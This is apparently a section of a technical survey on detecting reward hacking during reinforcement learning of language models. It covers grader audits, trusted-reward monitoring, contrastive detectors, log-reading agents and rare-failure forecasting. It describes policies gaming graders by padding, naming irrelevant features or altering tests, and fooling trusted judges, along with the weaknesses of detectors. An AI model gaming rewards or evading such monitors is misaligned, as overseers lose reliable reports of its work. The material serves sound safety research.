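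*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes fuzzing a real model's training environments with a "hack agent", an AI agent that tried known exploits and looked for new ones. The developers fixed the flaws it found and repeated the process until it could not hack any environment. They also audited episodes throughout training, which is sensible because a stronger attacker often finds exploits that a weaker one missed.

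A fuzzer can also test whether a grader ranks responses correctly, which GRPO depends on. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each grader ranked the worse of two higher. One grader made this error 21% of the time, and the policy later exploited it by naming irrelevant features. Another grader, whose errors were random, made it 31% of the time but was not exploited in this way. The auditor therefore also has to check whether the grader tends to score responses too high, as the exploited grader did. This audit worked partly because some test explanations were padded, and padding was the exploit the policy found.

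### Tracking a trusted reward during training

During training, a lab can run a slower, more accurate grader on a sample of episodes while the policy learns only from the usual grader. If the gap between the two graders' scores grows, training may be amplifying the usual grader's errors. The sample has to come from the current policy because a grader's error rate can change a lot within a run.

Regular sampling also helps because an error becomes easier to find as training amplifies it. In the last section's example, the exploit grew from 0.01% of responses to about 0.5% by step 10. Auditing 2,200 responses before training would have had a 20% chance of finding it. Spreading those audits over steps 0 to 10, with 200 per step, raises the chance to 96%. The lab could then fix the grader and go back to an earlier version of the model.

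This calculation assumes that the exploit grows steadily and that the auditor recognises it. A single wrong reward may look like an ordinary mistake, so each time the auditor finds one, they should search the log for similar episodes and check whether they are becoming more common.

The policy can learn to fool the trusted grader too, even if it is never trained on that grader's scores. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which policies trained with reasoning models as judges fooled the more trusted judge that the researchers used to check them. The gap between the two scores could then stay small while the work got worse. Occasional checks of a different kind, such as running the code or asking an expert, are the best protection against this.

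### Comparing trajectories with one another

A hack may be easier to notice next to honest attempts. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) tested this on 517 synthetic coding trajectories that software engineers had checked. A little over half contained a hack. GPT-5.2 had a macro F1 of 0.45 when it was given one trajectory at a time and 0.63 when it was given ten together. The paper describes 0.63 as the share of hacks detected, but macro F1 also depends on false alarms.

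Models were fairly good at identifying mechanical hacks, such as changing a test, and scored about 0.6 to 0.95 at naming the right category. For hacks that require understanding what the user wanted, such as manipulating the style of the code, they scored between 0 and 0.4. Detectors also tended to excuse a hack if the user in the trajectory had accepted the result.

Detection improved when more of the trajectories in a group were honest, which is promising for catching a hack early. But even the most favourable test had one hack for every nine honest trajectories. In one analysis, detectors unanimously flagged 3.5% of honest trajectories. At that rate, a million episodes containing 100 exploits would produce about 35,000 false alarms. Even if the detectors caught every exploit, an audit of 200 flagged episodes would have only a 43% chance of finding one.

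### Agents that read the training log

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent that investigates a whole training run. To test it, they trained Qwen3-4B with an AI judge and added a bonus of 0.5 whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as particular words or self-praise. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478.

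The agent could read the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the size of the bonus. It compared early and late responses, guessed what the shortcut was, and wrote programs to count how often it appeared. It then estimated the step at which the shortcut began to spread. It detected the hacking in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by 20 steps on average. Each run cost about five cents to monitor. Two simpler monitors, which examined three responses at each of 16 fixed steps, missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

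General-purpose coding agents with access to the same logs also detected all six, but were less accurate about when the hacking began. Being able to compare different stages of training therefore seems to matter more than the specialised design. An early version of the agent that looked mainly at the first and last steps noticed the hacking but dated it to step 631 instead of 116.

The test leaves out the two runs without hacking, so it gives no false alarm rate. Each run had only one planted shortcut, and the agent read the logs after training had finished. Wang and colleagues defined the start of hacking as the point where at least 15% of the highest-scoring responses used the shortcut. The results therefore show that an agent can recognise an error after training has amplified it, but they don't show that it can find one that is still rare.

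Moya and colleagues proved that no guarantee is possible from the log alone, so the agent depends on background knowledge, such as the fact that praising an answer doesn't make it better. A shortcut that looks like good work would be harder to spot.

### Extrapolating to rarer errors

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of behaviour that is too rare to appear in a test. For each query, they measure the probability that the model's response shows the behaviour, which can be small without being zero. They then use the queries with the highest probabilities to predict how high the probability would go in a much larger set. If $p_n$ is the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds, the method assumes that, for large *n*,

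$$-\ln(-\ln p_n) = c + d\,\ln n$$

and fits the constants *c* and *d* to the ten highest probabilities in the test. For example, suppose one query in 100 has a probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. The line through these two points predicts 4.6% for one query in 10,000 and 13% for one in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability of success for any single query among 90,000 that tried to elicit dangerous chemical or biological information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low.

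To apply this to a grader, a lab would treat each training task as a query and measure the probability that the policy gives a wrong response and is rewarded for it. That would require several things:

- **An accurate and cheap test for wrong rewards.** A false alarm rate of 0.1% would hide a true probability of 0.01%. For a known trigger phrase, the lab can calculate the probability from the model itself, but it has no such test for an exploit nobody has thought of.
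- **The same mix of tasks.** Jones and colleagues assume that the test queries and the later ones come from the same distribution, while developers often change the tasks during training.
- **A fixed policy.** Each update changes the probabilities. A forecast could tell the lab how often the current policy would produce an exploit, but not how far training would amplify it.
- **A smooth trend.** If a loophole exists only in one rare family of tasks, a sample without that family gives no hint of it.

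The most realistic use is therefore to estimate whether a policy will produce a known exploit often enough to learn it.

Other methods make rare failures more common in the sample and then correct for this with weights. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly gives more of the sampling budget to partly written responses that seem likely to end in failure. Like a filter, these methods can miss some kinds of failure. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that reweighted estimates could be far too low when the amplified sample contained few of the kinds of failure that the real model produced. They could also be far too high if one very rare failure appeared by chance and got a huge weight. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports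 close agreement with direct sampling, but only for behaviour common enough for direct sampling to measure.

### What labs should report

Gupta and Joshi end their survey with a list of what studies of RLVR should report. Much of it concerns whether an improvement is real, such as using benchmarks released after the model's training data. Several items would also help with rare systematic errors:

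| Item | How it helps | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FPR and FNR on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training | Reveals errors that have grown | An exploit that spreads and gets fixed in mid-run |
| Attacks on graders that are models | Can find triggers before the policy does | Flaws in test suites and the systems that run them |
| A trusted reward beside the training reward | Shows when the two diverge | Errors that both graders make |
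| Results from several random seeds | Some runs find an exploit that others miss | Exploits that need longer training or a stronger policy |
| Audited reference answers | Removes a source of repeated errors | Faults in the comparison with those answers |
| Example trajectories filtered by true reward | Stops a policy from learning hacks by imitation | Hacks that it discovers by itself |

The trusted reward is probably the most useful of these, because it can reveal an exploit nobody anticipated. Filtering example trajectories may matter more than it seems. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models learned from examples, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of the models began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed.

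The protocol includes a confidence interval on the grader's Youden's J but sets no minimum number of audits. A lab could follow it by auditing 500 rewarded responses at the start of training and 500 at the end. If the lab found no errors, it could rule out only error rates above 0.6% at either point. Labs should also report how they chose the audited episodes, how many came from each type of task, and the upper limit on the error rate wherever they found no errors.
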